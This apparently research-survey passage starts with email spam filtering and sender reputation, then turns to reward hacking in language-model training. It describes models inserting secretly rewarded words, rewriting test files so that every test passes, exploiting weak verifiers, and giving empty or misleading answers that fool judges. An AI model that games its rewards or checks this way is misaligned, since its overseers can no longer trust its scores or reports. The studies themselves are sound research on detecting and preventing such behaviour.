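Some spammers then turned to stealing accounts, which gave them the owners' good reputations and address books. From April 2010, attackers tried more than a million stolen sets of login details a day and got into more than 100,000 Gmail accounts a day. Google began to assess the risk of each login, which checked who was logging in rather than the text of the email or the sender's reputation. This defence worked, and Hearn reported two years later that this kind of theft was largely over on Gmail.

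Spammers can also build up a domain's reputation before using it to send spam. Mueller (2015), in *Dec 17*, describes a pattern in the logs of the email provider Fastmail. A spammer with a new domain first sent a few clean messages through reputable providers so that the domain would gain some of their good reputation. Seconds later, the spammer's own servers sent most of the mail from the same domain with valid SPF and DKIM, hoping to get it delivered before users could report it.

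This works only if the spammer can send the messages before the scores update. Gmail's first system took hours to update its scores, and Hearn recalls that Google eventually had to replace it with one that recalculated them continuously. Each attempt uses up a domain, and the faster the domain's score falls, the fewer messages it delivers.

These defences also harm honest senders. A new sender has no history, and according to Word to the Wise, some providers limit its mail or put it in the spam folder until enough recipients retrieve it. A company with an established mailing list can wait out this period more easily than a small club with an urgent announcement. A small mistake can also ruin a sender's reputation. In another case from Word to the Wise, a client mistyped one number in its SPF record and authorised 16.8 million internet addresses instead of eight. Spammers at some of those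 addresses sent mail that passed SPF in the client's name, and the client's own mail started going to spam folders.

### Google's rules for bulk senders

In February 2024, Google made many of these checks mandatory for bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day. A domain that reaches this number once remains a bulk sender permanently. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and their marketing messages must let recipients unsubscribe with one click. They should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints on a mailing of 5,000.

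Google may delay mail that fails authentication, reject it, or put it in the spam folder. A sender with too many complaints gets worse delivery and loses the right to ask Google for help with it. In November 2025 Google announced stricter enforcement, including permanent rejections, though Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the requirements hadn't changed. The same notice was still on Google's page in August 2026.

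*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Google required some form of authentication from all senders in 2022. In October 2024, Google announced a further 65% drop under the new rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year, according to tech360.tv.

These figures measure authentication, and the amount of spam may have changed much less. A company that adds a DKIM signature to its newsletter, or a spammer who adds one to spam, lowers the count of unauthenticated messages without sending less mail. Forgeries surely account for some of the drop, but the totals don't separate them from mail whose senders started authenticating it. Of the new rules, only the limit on complaints measures whether people want the mail, and Google's announcement gave no complaint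 figures.

The rules also had little room to make a visible improvement. When Google announced them in 2023, it said Gmail already stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both numbers are right, at most about 15 million got through each day across all Gmail users.

### How much of the improvement do these checks explain?

Hearn wrote in 2014 that, from Gmail's point of view, the spam war had been won for the time being, and credited much of this to reputation and the rising price of accounts. But Google's text filters were improving in the same years. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe a system that learned new rules from huge numbers of messages and features, and mention that the parts of the filter overlap. Because one part may catch a message that another would have caught, counting what each part blocked would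 not show how much each contributed.

The parts also depend on each other. The text filter's verdicts affect a sender's reputation score, which the rest of the system then uses as evidence. User reports train both. Google would have to run the same mail through the system with one part switched off at a time to measure how much each contributes, and none of these accounts describes such a test.

According to Metro's summary, Gmail could authenticate only about 40% of spam in 2006, compared with 74% of legitimate mail. Gmail could therefore have rejected at most about 40% of spam based directly on the reputation of authenticated domains, and other checks had to catch the rest. Reputation may have helped more by protecting legitimate mail. If a filter can accept messages from senders like eBay without checking their text, it can be stricter with unknown senders and still reject few legitimate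 messages.

That benefit probably grew as more senders adopted the standards. According to a later Google post, which Baxter republished on a forum, 91.4% of legitimate mail was authenticated.

The spammers' behaviour is better evidence that the checks mattered. They bought accounts by the thousand, stole passwords and warmed up new domains, all of which took far more money or effort than rewording an advertisement. They would have had little reason to do this if rewording had been enough to get their mail delivered.

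## A keyword planted in a language model's reward

In May 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that sells reinforcement learning as an online service, trained small language models on writing tasks and secretly added a reward for one arbitrary word. Unlike spammers, who know a filter exists and try to get past it, the models were given no information about the check. In almost every reported run, at least half of the outputs contained the word within 100 training updates.

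### The set-up

The main model in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. It trained for 100 steps on batches of 128 outputs. Most prompts asked for a short text under constraints that a program can check. A text about the benefits of exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, use no commas or capital letters, and include "energy" at least twice. That prompt had nine constraints, and the visible score was normally the average over all of them. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained the planted word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. The training reward combined the two:

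reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The weight w sets how much the word affects the reward, and Prime Intellect doesn't give the value it used. The prompts never mentioned the word or the hidden score, so the model could only discover this reward by writing the word for some other reason.

The word "silver" has nothing to do with exercise, and a program can detect it with certainty, so it is clear when hacking occurs. But the visible score also consists of surface checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the texts became better or worse to read.

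Prime Intellect used the same post to launch a programme offering free credits and prizes for reward hacking experiments on its platform, so it has an interest in showing that small experiments are informative. It stresses that one experiment took only half an hour and cost $0.64. It also published the test environment, so others can check the results.

### Starting frequency and speed

In one experiment, the researchers dropped the constraints and asked for a story about an ancient forest. They planted six words, each in a separate run, and counted the steps until half of the stories contained the word.

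| Planted word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no word is too rare for training to amplify, and that rare hacks are just slow.

The starting percentages for the rare words are reported to two decimal places, but they are less precise than that. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, or five batches. If the sample was 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One more story that happened to include "Tuesday" would have doubled its percentage.

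For words above 1%, Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the starting frequency saves three to five steps. Extending this rule down from "midnight" predicts 25 to 30 steps for "copper", which took 45. The extra delay makes sense because, at a starting frequency of 0.31%, about two thirds of batches contain no "copper", and an update can't reinforce a word that no output contains.

### How a rare word spreads

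According to Prime Intellect's training documentation, the company's procedure by default compares each output's reward with its group's average, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight stories, as in the sample settings of Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, and w is 0.2.

1. One of the eight stories happens to contain "Tuesday". If none did, the hidden score would be 0 for all of them and would not affect the comparison.
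2. All eight have a visible score of 0.8. The seven stories without the word get a reward of 0.64, and the one with it gets 0.84. The average is 0.665, so the "Tuesday" story ends up at +0.175 and the others at −0.025.
3. The update makes the "Tuesday" story more likely, including the word itself. More of the later groups then contain it, so its growth speeds up.
4. Once all eight stories in a group contain the word, the hidden score is the same for all of them and no longer affects the comparison.

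A low visible score can stop this process at the second step. If the "Tuesday" story had a visible score of only 0.5, its reward would be 0.60, below the others' 0.64, and the update would make the story less likely.

If the procedure divided by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek's does, one story containing "Tuesday" in a group with seven otherwise equal stories without it would get +2.65, however small w was. Even a tiny accidental bonus can therefore have a strong effect if nothing else separates the outputs.

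Prime Intellect also found that the hidden score varied most within groups around when the word appeared in half of the outputs, and presents this as the mechanism behind its other findings. But any score that is either 0 or 1 varies most when half of the values are 1, so this adds little evidence.

Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. Among the other words the researchers tracked, "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. They think the model switched from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a named day fits better. Rewarding "copper" had almost no side effects, since copper-coloured leaves already fit in a forest. A reward for a single word can therefore change what the whole text is about, whereas a spammer can add "Thursday" below an advertisement without changing the offer.

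### Is any word too rare?

Nobody outside the company seems to have published an exact replication, but other teams have run similar experiments. Their results suggest that some patterns are too rare to become dominant within a normal training run.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using language models as judges. Some of these judges accept empty answers, such as a single curly bracket. The researchers first taught the model to give such answers at chosen rates, then calculated how many rewarded outputs per step each type would initially produce, based on how often the model gives it and how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took off, the first to take off was the one with the highest calculated number of rewarded outputs. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified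 the first exploit in only six of those runs.

No exploit that started below 1.92 rewarded outputs per step spread within the 300 steps of the main runs. "Tuesday" started at about 0.2 per step but reached nearly half of the stories in 100 steps. It had no writing constraints to compete with, while the empty answers competed with correct ones. Prime Intellect's learning rate was also 100 times higher, though the two rates may not be comparable because its service trains only a small set of added parameters. How common an exploit must be at the start to spread evidently depends on the task and the training settings.

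Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest parallel experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on a language model's scores plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature. On instruction-following tasks, a bonus for "empower" and similar wording led to hacking from about step 116. On health questions, a bonus for closing phrases such as "feel free" led to hacking from step 91. Hacking on the health questions began later, at step 133, when they cut the bonus to 0.3, and earlier, at step 70, when they raised it to 1.0.

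Wang and colleagues planted eight features, two of which never became common in the model's output. They suspect that these two were too rare and would have needed much longer training, but they didn't test this. Training with the bonus for "empower" also lowered the model's score on a separate test of instruction following, from 31.7 to 27.3. Training without a bonus raised it to 33.3.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports another negative result. EleutherAI initially tried to produce hacking in Qwen 3 coding models through reinforcement learning, and failed.

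### Competition from the visible task

Prime Intellect then kept "silver" as the planted word and changed how the constraints counted towards the visible score.

| What the visible score required | Visible score in training | Steps until half had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints met, otherwise 0 | Near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest constraint | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one constraint | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
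| Average of all constraints | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven constraints | 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

In the first three rows, nearly all outputs had the same visible score, so which output ranked higher depended on whether it contained the word. In the last two rows, outputs also differed in how many constraints they met, and the updates partly rewarded meeting more constraints instead. Prime Intellect therefore recommends tasks of moderate difficulty.

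The evidence for the exact order is weak because the company gives one figure per condition and mentions no repeated runs. The two rows with averages differ by 19 steps, although the same explanation applies to both. "Any one constraint" and "average of all constraints" should behave differently, but they are only seven steps apart.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show how much such timings can vary. They trained models on coding problems with a loophole in the tests, running each of eight set-ups ten times. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average. An error of that size on a figure of 58 steps would be about 14 steps, and a single run is less reliable than a median of five. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is probably real, but the order of the figures between them could be due to chance.

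Lyu and colleagues found stronger evidence that hard problems encourage hacking. They compared 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their set of problems. In seven pairs, an exploit spread on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Correct answers to hard problems are rare, so an accepted exploit scores further above the rest of its group.

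Easy tasks may seem safe in their experiment and risky in Prime Intellect's because the exploits work differently. A curly bracket replaces a correct answer that would have earned the same reward, so the model gains little from it on an easy problem. But the model can add "silver" to a text that already meets every constraint and still raise its reward.

### When forbidding the word backfires

In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v". "Silver" spread faster in this run even though it breaks the rule, but the company doesn't say by how many steps. The company says the visible score was hard to raise because many ordinary words contain a "v". Once that score stopped improving, the hidden score determined the comparisons.

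A rough calculation shows why the rule didn't stop the model from using "silver". If the rule was a tenth constraint and the visible score was the average of all ten, breaking it lowered the reward by (1 − w)/10, while "silver" added w. Using the word therefore raised the reward whenever w was more than 1/11, or about 9%. A text that contained "have" or "every" had already broken the rule, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty. A ban of this kind works only if breaking it lowers the reward by more than the exploit adds. Penalties can also fail because the model finds substitute wording, as has happened when particular words in a model's written reasoning were penalized.

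Telling the model to avoid the topic also backfired. Prime Intellect compared three versions of the prompt on Llama models with one and three billion parameters. The table shows the number of steps before the use of "silver" rose sharply.

| Added instruction | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 |

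The company suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models handle "do not" poorly. It could have tested this by counting how often each version of the prompt produced "silver" before training, but it doesn't report that count. If the instructions had made no difference, the one about metals would still have led to the fastest hacking in both models one time in nine. The permission to optimise sped up hacking in the smaller model and apparently prevented it in the larger one. This difference may also be due to chance. Models larger than these two follow instructions better, so the result may not apply to them.

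### Words that OpenAI rewarded by accident

Large models can pick up rewarded words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them.

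The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of "goblin". Such words also became more common in training outputs without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in outputs with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs, some of which contained the words, reinforced their use. A reward limited to one setting thus affected the model's language elsewhere, an effect that Prime Intellect's experiment didn't test for.

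### Training dynamics or specification?

Prime Intellect argues that training dynamics matter more in reward hacking than a badly specified reward, which is the usual explanation. Its reasoning is that the same reward function can lead to hacking or not, depending on how much the model can still gain from the visible task.

Its experiments support a narrower claim, because the comparisons changed the specification as well as the dynamics. Scoring the constraints by "all", "any" or average produces three different reward functions, and the ban on "v" adds another. Changing the constraints also affected only how quickly "silver" spread, since the word reached half of the outputs in all five runs in the table. If w had been zero, nothing would have rewarded the word.

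Deng and colleagues tested the dynamics more cleanly by keeping the starting model and the reward the same and changing only the order of the training problems. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four promising orders. In real training, models given these orders took 97% longer on average to reach the point where half of their outputs exploited the loophole than models given four standard orders. They also found that a model that exploits a loophole more often at the start doesn't always reach that point sooner, so starting frequency is a less reliable guide than the forest stories suggest.

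A delay like this helps a developer who can stop training in time, but the reward still favours the exploit. To reduce its models' use of "goblin" and related words, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words even more than its predecessor.

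## Whether training amplifies a verifier's errors or inherits them

Prime Intellect's planted word shows that training can make a rare and irrelevant feature dominant. In Zhang's study of weak code tests, however, false accepts made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training. Researchers have drawn two opposing conclusions from results like these. Some conclude that training inherits the verifier's errors, meaning that a policy keeps roughly its initial mix of correct outputs and false accepts while both become more common at the expense of rejected outputs. Others conclude that training amplifies the errors by shifting the mix towards false accepts. A developer can measure the problem on the starting model if the errors are inherited, but that measurement is a poor guide to the final model if training amplifies them.

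### Why the odds could stay the same

Many training procedures penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total. For each prompt, the quantity r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] must therefore be the same for every output y, where r(y) is the reward, π₀(y) the starting probability and π(y) the new one. Solving for π(y) gives

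π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A correct output and a false accept both have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the check, and 60% fail it. With β at 0.5, these shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. The model passes far more often, but correct answers still outnumber false accepts by 3 to 1. By the same argument, the 20 to 1 odds in the earlier example of an accurate verifier would stay the same.

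*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as its baseline and points out that the share of false accepts pooled over all prompts can change even when the odds for each prompt stay fixed. Suppose a model passes an easy question 90% of the time, always correctly, and a hard one 10% of the time, with half of those passes false. False accepts are then 5% of everything accepted. If training raises both pass rates to 100%, that share rises to 25%, although the mix of true and false accepts on each question has not changed. A rising pooled share is therefore not enough to show amplification.

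### How one prompt affects another

Real training moves towards the optimum in small steps, often with a weak penalty or, as in Zhang's runs, none. These steps can change the relative frequency of outputs even on a single prompt. If two outputs earn the same reward, a simple gradient update favours the one that is already more common, and its lead grows until nearly all outputs pass the verifier. Training therefore favours whichever is more common at the start, correct answers or false accepts.

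A larger departure arises because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes its answers to others. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of the policy's outputs. Subtracting this average from the reward gives an accepted output +0.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Suppose also that the model gives a particular wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and that updates carry over fully between prompts.

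- If the verifier accepts the answer on 80% of prompts, the net push is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.20, and the answer becomes more common.
- If the verifier accepts it on 20% of prompts, the net push is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.40, and the answer becomes rarer.

Li and colleagues call the fraction of prompts that accept the same wrong answer its universality. In this simple case, the net push toward that answer equals its universality minus the pass rate. Every prompt reinforces a wrong answer that they all accept, but if only one prompt accepts it, all the others push against it. As the pass rate rises, a wrong answer needs higher universality to be reinforced, so training can amplify it early and suppress it later.

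A model gives the same wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others, so the general formula weights prompts more heavily where the model often produces the answer and where updates carry over strongly. The formula covers only one of several ways prompts affect each other. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the remaining effects were about as large, and the formula predicted the direction of the total effect from other prompts in 70% of individual cases.

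### A test with 64 multiplication questions

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied two digits between 2 and 9, so there were 64 questions, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each question, the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen answer from the 99 wrong ones. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. An ordinary audit would have found the same error rate each time, because the number of wrong answers accepted per question never changed.

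Before training, the model was right 44% of the time, and false accepts made up about 13% of accepted answers. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, after 400 updates, averaged over ten runs. The learning rate sets the size of each update.

| Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on 1 question | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
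| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

At every learning rate, the universal wrong answer did better than the one that worked on a single question. But the learning rate determined whether either answer increased its share. At 0.001, the universal answer's average gain came mostly from a few runs. Its final share ranged from 2% to 56% and was below the starting share in half the runs. At 0.003, its share rose in all ten runs.

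To test whether shared parameters caused the difference, the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model. Universality then had almost no effect. Even when the same wrong answer worked on all 64 questions, its share fell by 9 points and the copies reached 96% accuracy, compared with 84% for the shared model.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point brought the results closer to inheritance, as the formula predicts, but this was harmful where training would otherwise have removed errors. When the verifier accepted a particular wrong answer on only one question, a strong penalty kept the share of false accepts at its starting level and lowered final accuracy from 98% to 82%.

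The researchers also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per question, one shared by all questions and one specific to each. The first repair removed the shared answer and the second removed the 64 specific ones, so each closed 64 loopholes. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At 0.003, accuracy was 38 points higher with the first repair (95% interval 22 to 55). The verifier's own reward was at least 97% in all cases and did not reflect the difference.

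When each question had its own parameters, the gap was 6 points. Sharing parameters therefore explains most of the 38-point gap, but perhaps none of the 8-point gap at the lower rate. The experiment is also far from ordinary language model training, because the answers have two digits and the researchers taught the model the wrong answers beforehand. Nobody has yet measured universality weighted in this way for a full-sized language model and its verifier.

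### What the verdicts can't reveal

Moya and colleagues approached the question mathematically, treating training as a continuous process with a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct output. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then p(1 − q). It falls when

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

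Suppose the verifier accepts half of the outputs and q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 20%. Raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point then adds 0.8 points of correct outputs if q stays the same. If q rises by more than 1.6 points over the same period, the model gets worse while its reward improves.

They identify two forces that drive q. False accepts contribute to each update in proportion to q, their share of accepted outputs, so q tends to grow faster when it is large. Whatever distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones may also be even more typical of false accepts, in which case learning from correct outputs makes false accepts more likely too. This second force can instead shrink q. In a simulation of a simple choice problem, the outcome depended on the starting value of q. Correctness improved when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started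 at 30%, and fell from the outset at 50%.

We can't tell from the training record which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues proved that the record isn't enough to determine whether any false accepts exist. They also proved that even someone who knows there are some can't be sure of identifying them from the record, and that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer false accepts without also risking correct outputs. The proof swaps the labels "correct" and "false accept" among the accepted outputs. Every verdict stays the same, but an update that used to remove false accepts now removes correct outputs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has the same limit, since it uses no information about correctness.

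These proofs concern guarantees that hold for every labelling consistent with the verdicts. A person who knows arithmetic can spot a wrong product in the log, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues supply such knowledge through audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is correct. Their method makes the false accepts found by audits less likely and removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so probability moves from false accepts to correct outputs. In the language model test that had ended with 2.2% correct outputs, auditing all accepted outputs raised the figure to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%.

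### Code tests that let bugs through

Any test of inheritance therefore needs a second, better check that the policy isn't trained on. Zhang had one because the tasks came from a public collection of basic Python problems, and a related project had written about 105 further tests for each. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the larger set, with the same 250 tasks and settings for both. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per group.

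Of the programs that passed the original tests, 14.5% failed the larger set in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Training on the better tests raised the pass rate on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points, and Zhang could rule out a gain above 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

False accepts during training also appeared on tasks where the starting model had already produced them. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Task rankings by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with task rankings by false accepts during training. On the tasks this audit flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false accepts, compared with 2% on the others.

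The models could have learned from these errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false accept, so all the reinforcement went to programs that failed the larger set. But the share of false accepts didn't grow. A follow-up doubled the training to 800 updates for two other small models and again found no growth, though it would probably have missed a four-point rise for one of them.

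This is the best evidence for inheritance under realistic conditions, because the errors came from tests that developers use. It is weaker evidence about longer or more intense training. The models improved by less than 3 points on new problems from the same collection, so training had changed them little in any direction.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had trouble getting models to hack even when it built the loopholes on purpose. It assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, from adding a particular comment to altering the test inputs. Each exploit had its own vulnerable verifier, which was compared with a secure one. In an example run with Qwen 3 models, the gap between the vulnerable and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs. Hacking rose sharply only when the prompt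 told the models to look for exploits.

A later experiment suggests that the starting model is one reason for the slow learning in the first experiment. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The slow learning may therefore reflect Qwen 3 more than reinforcement learning in general.

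### A small number of bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found strong amplification in a task where one trick works on every problem. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting either file.

When eight models trained directly on this task, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to select training data, so about 1.2% of the examples were cheats. The fine-tuned models still rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its outputs, nearly always by making the test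 accept anything, while Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same examples, stayed close to zero.

Inheritance can't explain the Qwen result, because cheating displaced correct solutions. But a universal loophole isn't enough to cause cheating, as the six models that didn't cheat without fine-tuning show. The policy also has to produce the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Random errors and systematic errors

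Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much verifier error training can tolerate. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the same collection of Python problems that Zhang used. They reversed every test result in randomly selected groups of outputs. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of nearly three points. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points lower than without errors, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

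Averaging explains most of this tolerance. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of each output's difference from the group average but doesn't change its size. If this happens 20% of the time, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, which is weaker but points in the same direction. The researchers redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong program would pass consistently.

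Egashira and colleagues compared such random errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the output contains. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. Systematic false rejects had the same effect, even when the verifier rejected every answer it recognised as English, which one model got around by learning to answer in Chinese.

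Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", the models began their mostly correct solutions with the word, and their accuracy plateaued below the level they reached with a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output.

Whether training amplifies a verifier's errors or inherits them depends on what else the model does when it uses the rewarded words. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases and compared how common each was at the start of training with the quality of the outputs containing it.

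| Phrase before training | Outputs with it better than average | Outputs with it worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase can spread, and accuracy levels off too early | Phrase tends to fade |

The verifier's error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. Accepting near misses on only one side of that number removed some false accepts but made the results worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

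The two papers are compatible, since Plesner and colleagues state that their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases. In one of their own experiments, they replaced the tests with a four-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results. The reward from this judge kept rising while the real score peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score peaked at 87%, close to the 90% reached with real tests. They trained only one model with each judge.

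### When each position holds

Training inherits a verifier's errors exactly only if the policy reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. Otherwise, the mix of correct and wrongly accepted answers can still stay roughly stable when each false accept works on only a few prompts, the model makes many different mistakes, and training changes it only slightly. Zhang's experiment meets all three conditions. Random errors that change at every attempt are also fairly harmless, because they don't consistently reward any particular mistake.

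Training is likely to amplify a verifier's errors when the same faulty method passes the verifier on many prompts and the model already uses it on them. The wrong outputs don't need to be identical. In Moya and colleagues' language model test, each prompt contained a hint with a different wrong answer that ended in the right two digits, and copying the hint always passed. Large updates add to the risk. In the multiplication experiment, they amplified even a wrong answer that passed on only one question.

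Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's results differ from those of Khalifa and colleagues because of universality, meaning how many tasks a loophole works on. A bug that slips past weak tests helps on one task, while a rewritten test file helps on all of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different models, tasks and starting behaviour. It also fits the results imperfectly, since it implies that task-specific errors should become rarer, and in Zhang's main experiment they stayed level. A direct test would train one language model against verifiers with equal error rates and vary only how many tasks share each loophole.

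## Checkers of mathematical answers and proofs

A mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of the words around it, so mathematics should suit automatic rewards better than most subjects. Developers either compare the model's final answer with a known one, using rules or a language model, or use a proof checker to test every step of a formal proof.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

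On one training question, a rule-based checker marked the model's answer of 45° wrong when the answer key had π/4, which is the same angle. On another, the key had C(n,4), the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the checker rejected the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A programmer can add a rule for each of these cases, but there are always more ways to write an answer.

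Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report both examples in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected model answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the key. Two people who labelled a sample agreed closely with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers that each of three widely used checkers rejected. The last column adds a dataset covering fields such as physics and finance.

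| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two parse the formulas. The paper's main figure of 14% false rejects matches Verl's average over the four mathematics datasets. The other two checkers average 7% to 8%. False accepts were rare, since at least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct.

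False rejects matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a checker rejects 7% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. Fewer than 2% of the rejected answers are correct when the policy is right 20% of the time, but 39% are correct when it is right 90% of the time. Each update makes those correct answers less likely. The false reject rate can also rise. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solve harder questions, whose answers take more complicated forms.

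Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false rejects only slowed learning, but they trained their models to add and subtract decimals, and the models could learn one answer form that always passed. When the answer key might contain either π/4 or 45°, the policy can't predict from the question which form will pass.

### Letting a language model compare the answers

A language model can work out that 45° equals π/4 without a special rule. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier that applies the Hugging Face rules first and passes only the rejected answers to a learned judge. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B without penalizing drift from the starting model.

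The model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests when trained with rules alone. Adding a small off-the-shelf judge after the rules raised the average to 57.3% and made training about a quarter longer. The gain was larger on science questions, where a different judge raised the score from 41.4% to 45.0%.

They then tried to improve the off-the-shelf judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning that had led to the same verdict as GPT-4o's. The new judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps of training a policy with it, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's score for the policy fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish.

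The next table compares this judge with three others. The accuracy columns cover only answers that the rules rejected. An example of a misleading opening is a sentence in which an AI assistant says it knows the answer is correct.

| Judge | Correct answers it accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Empty symbols accepted | Misleading openings accepted | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
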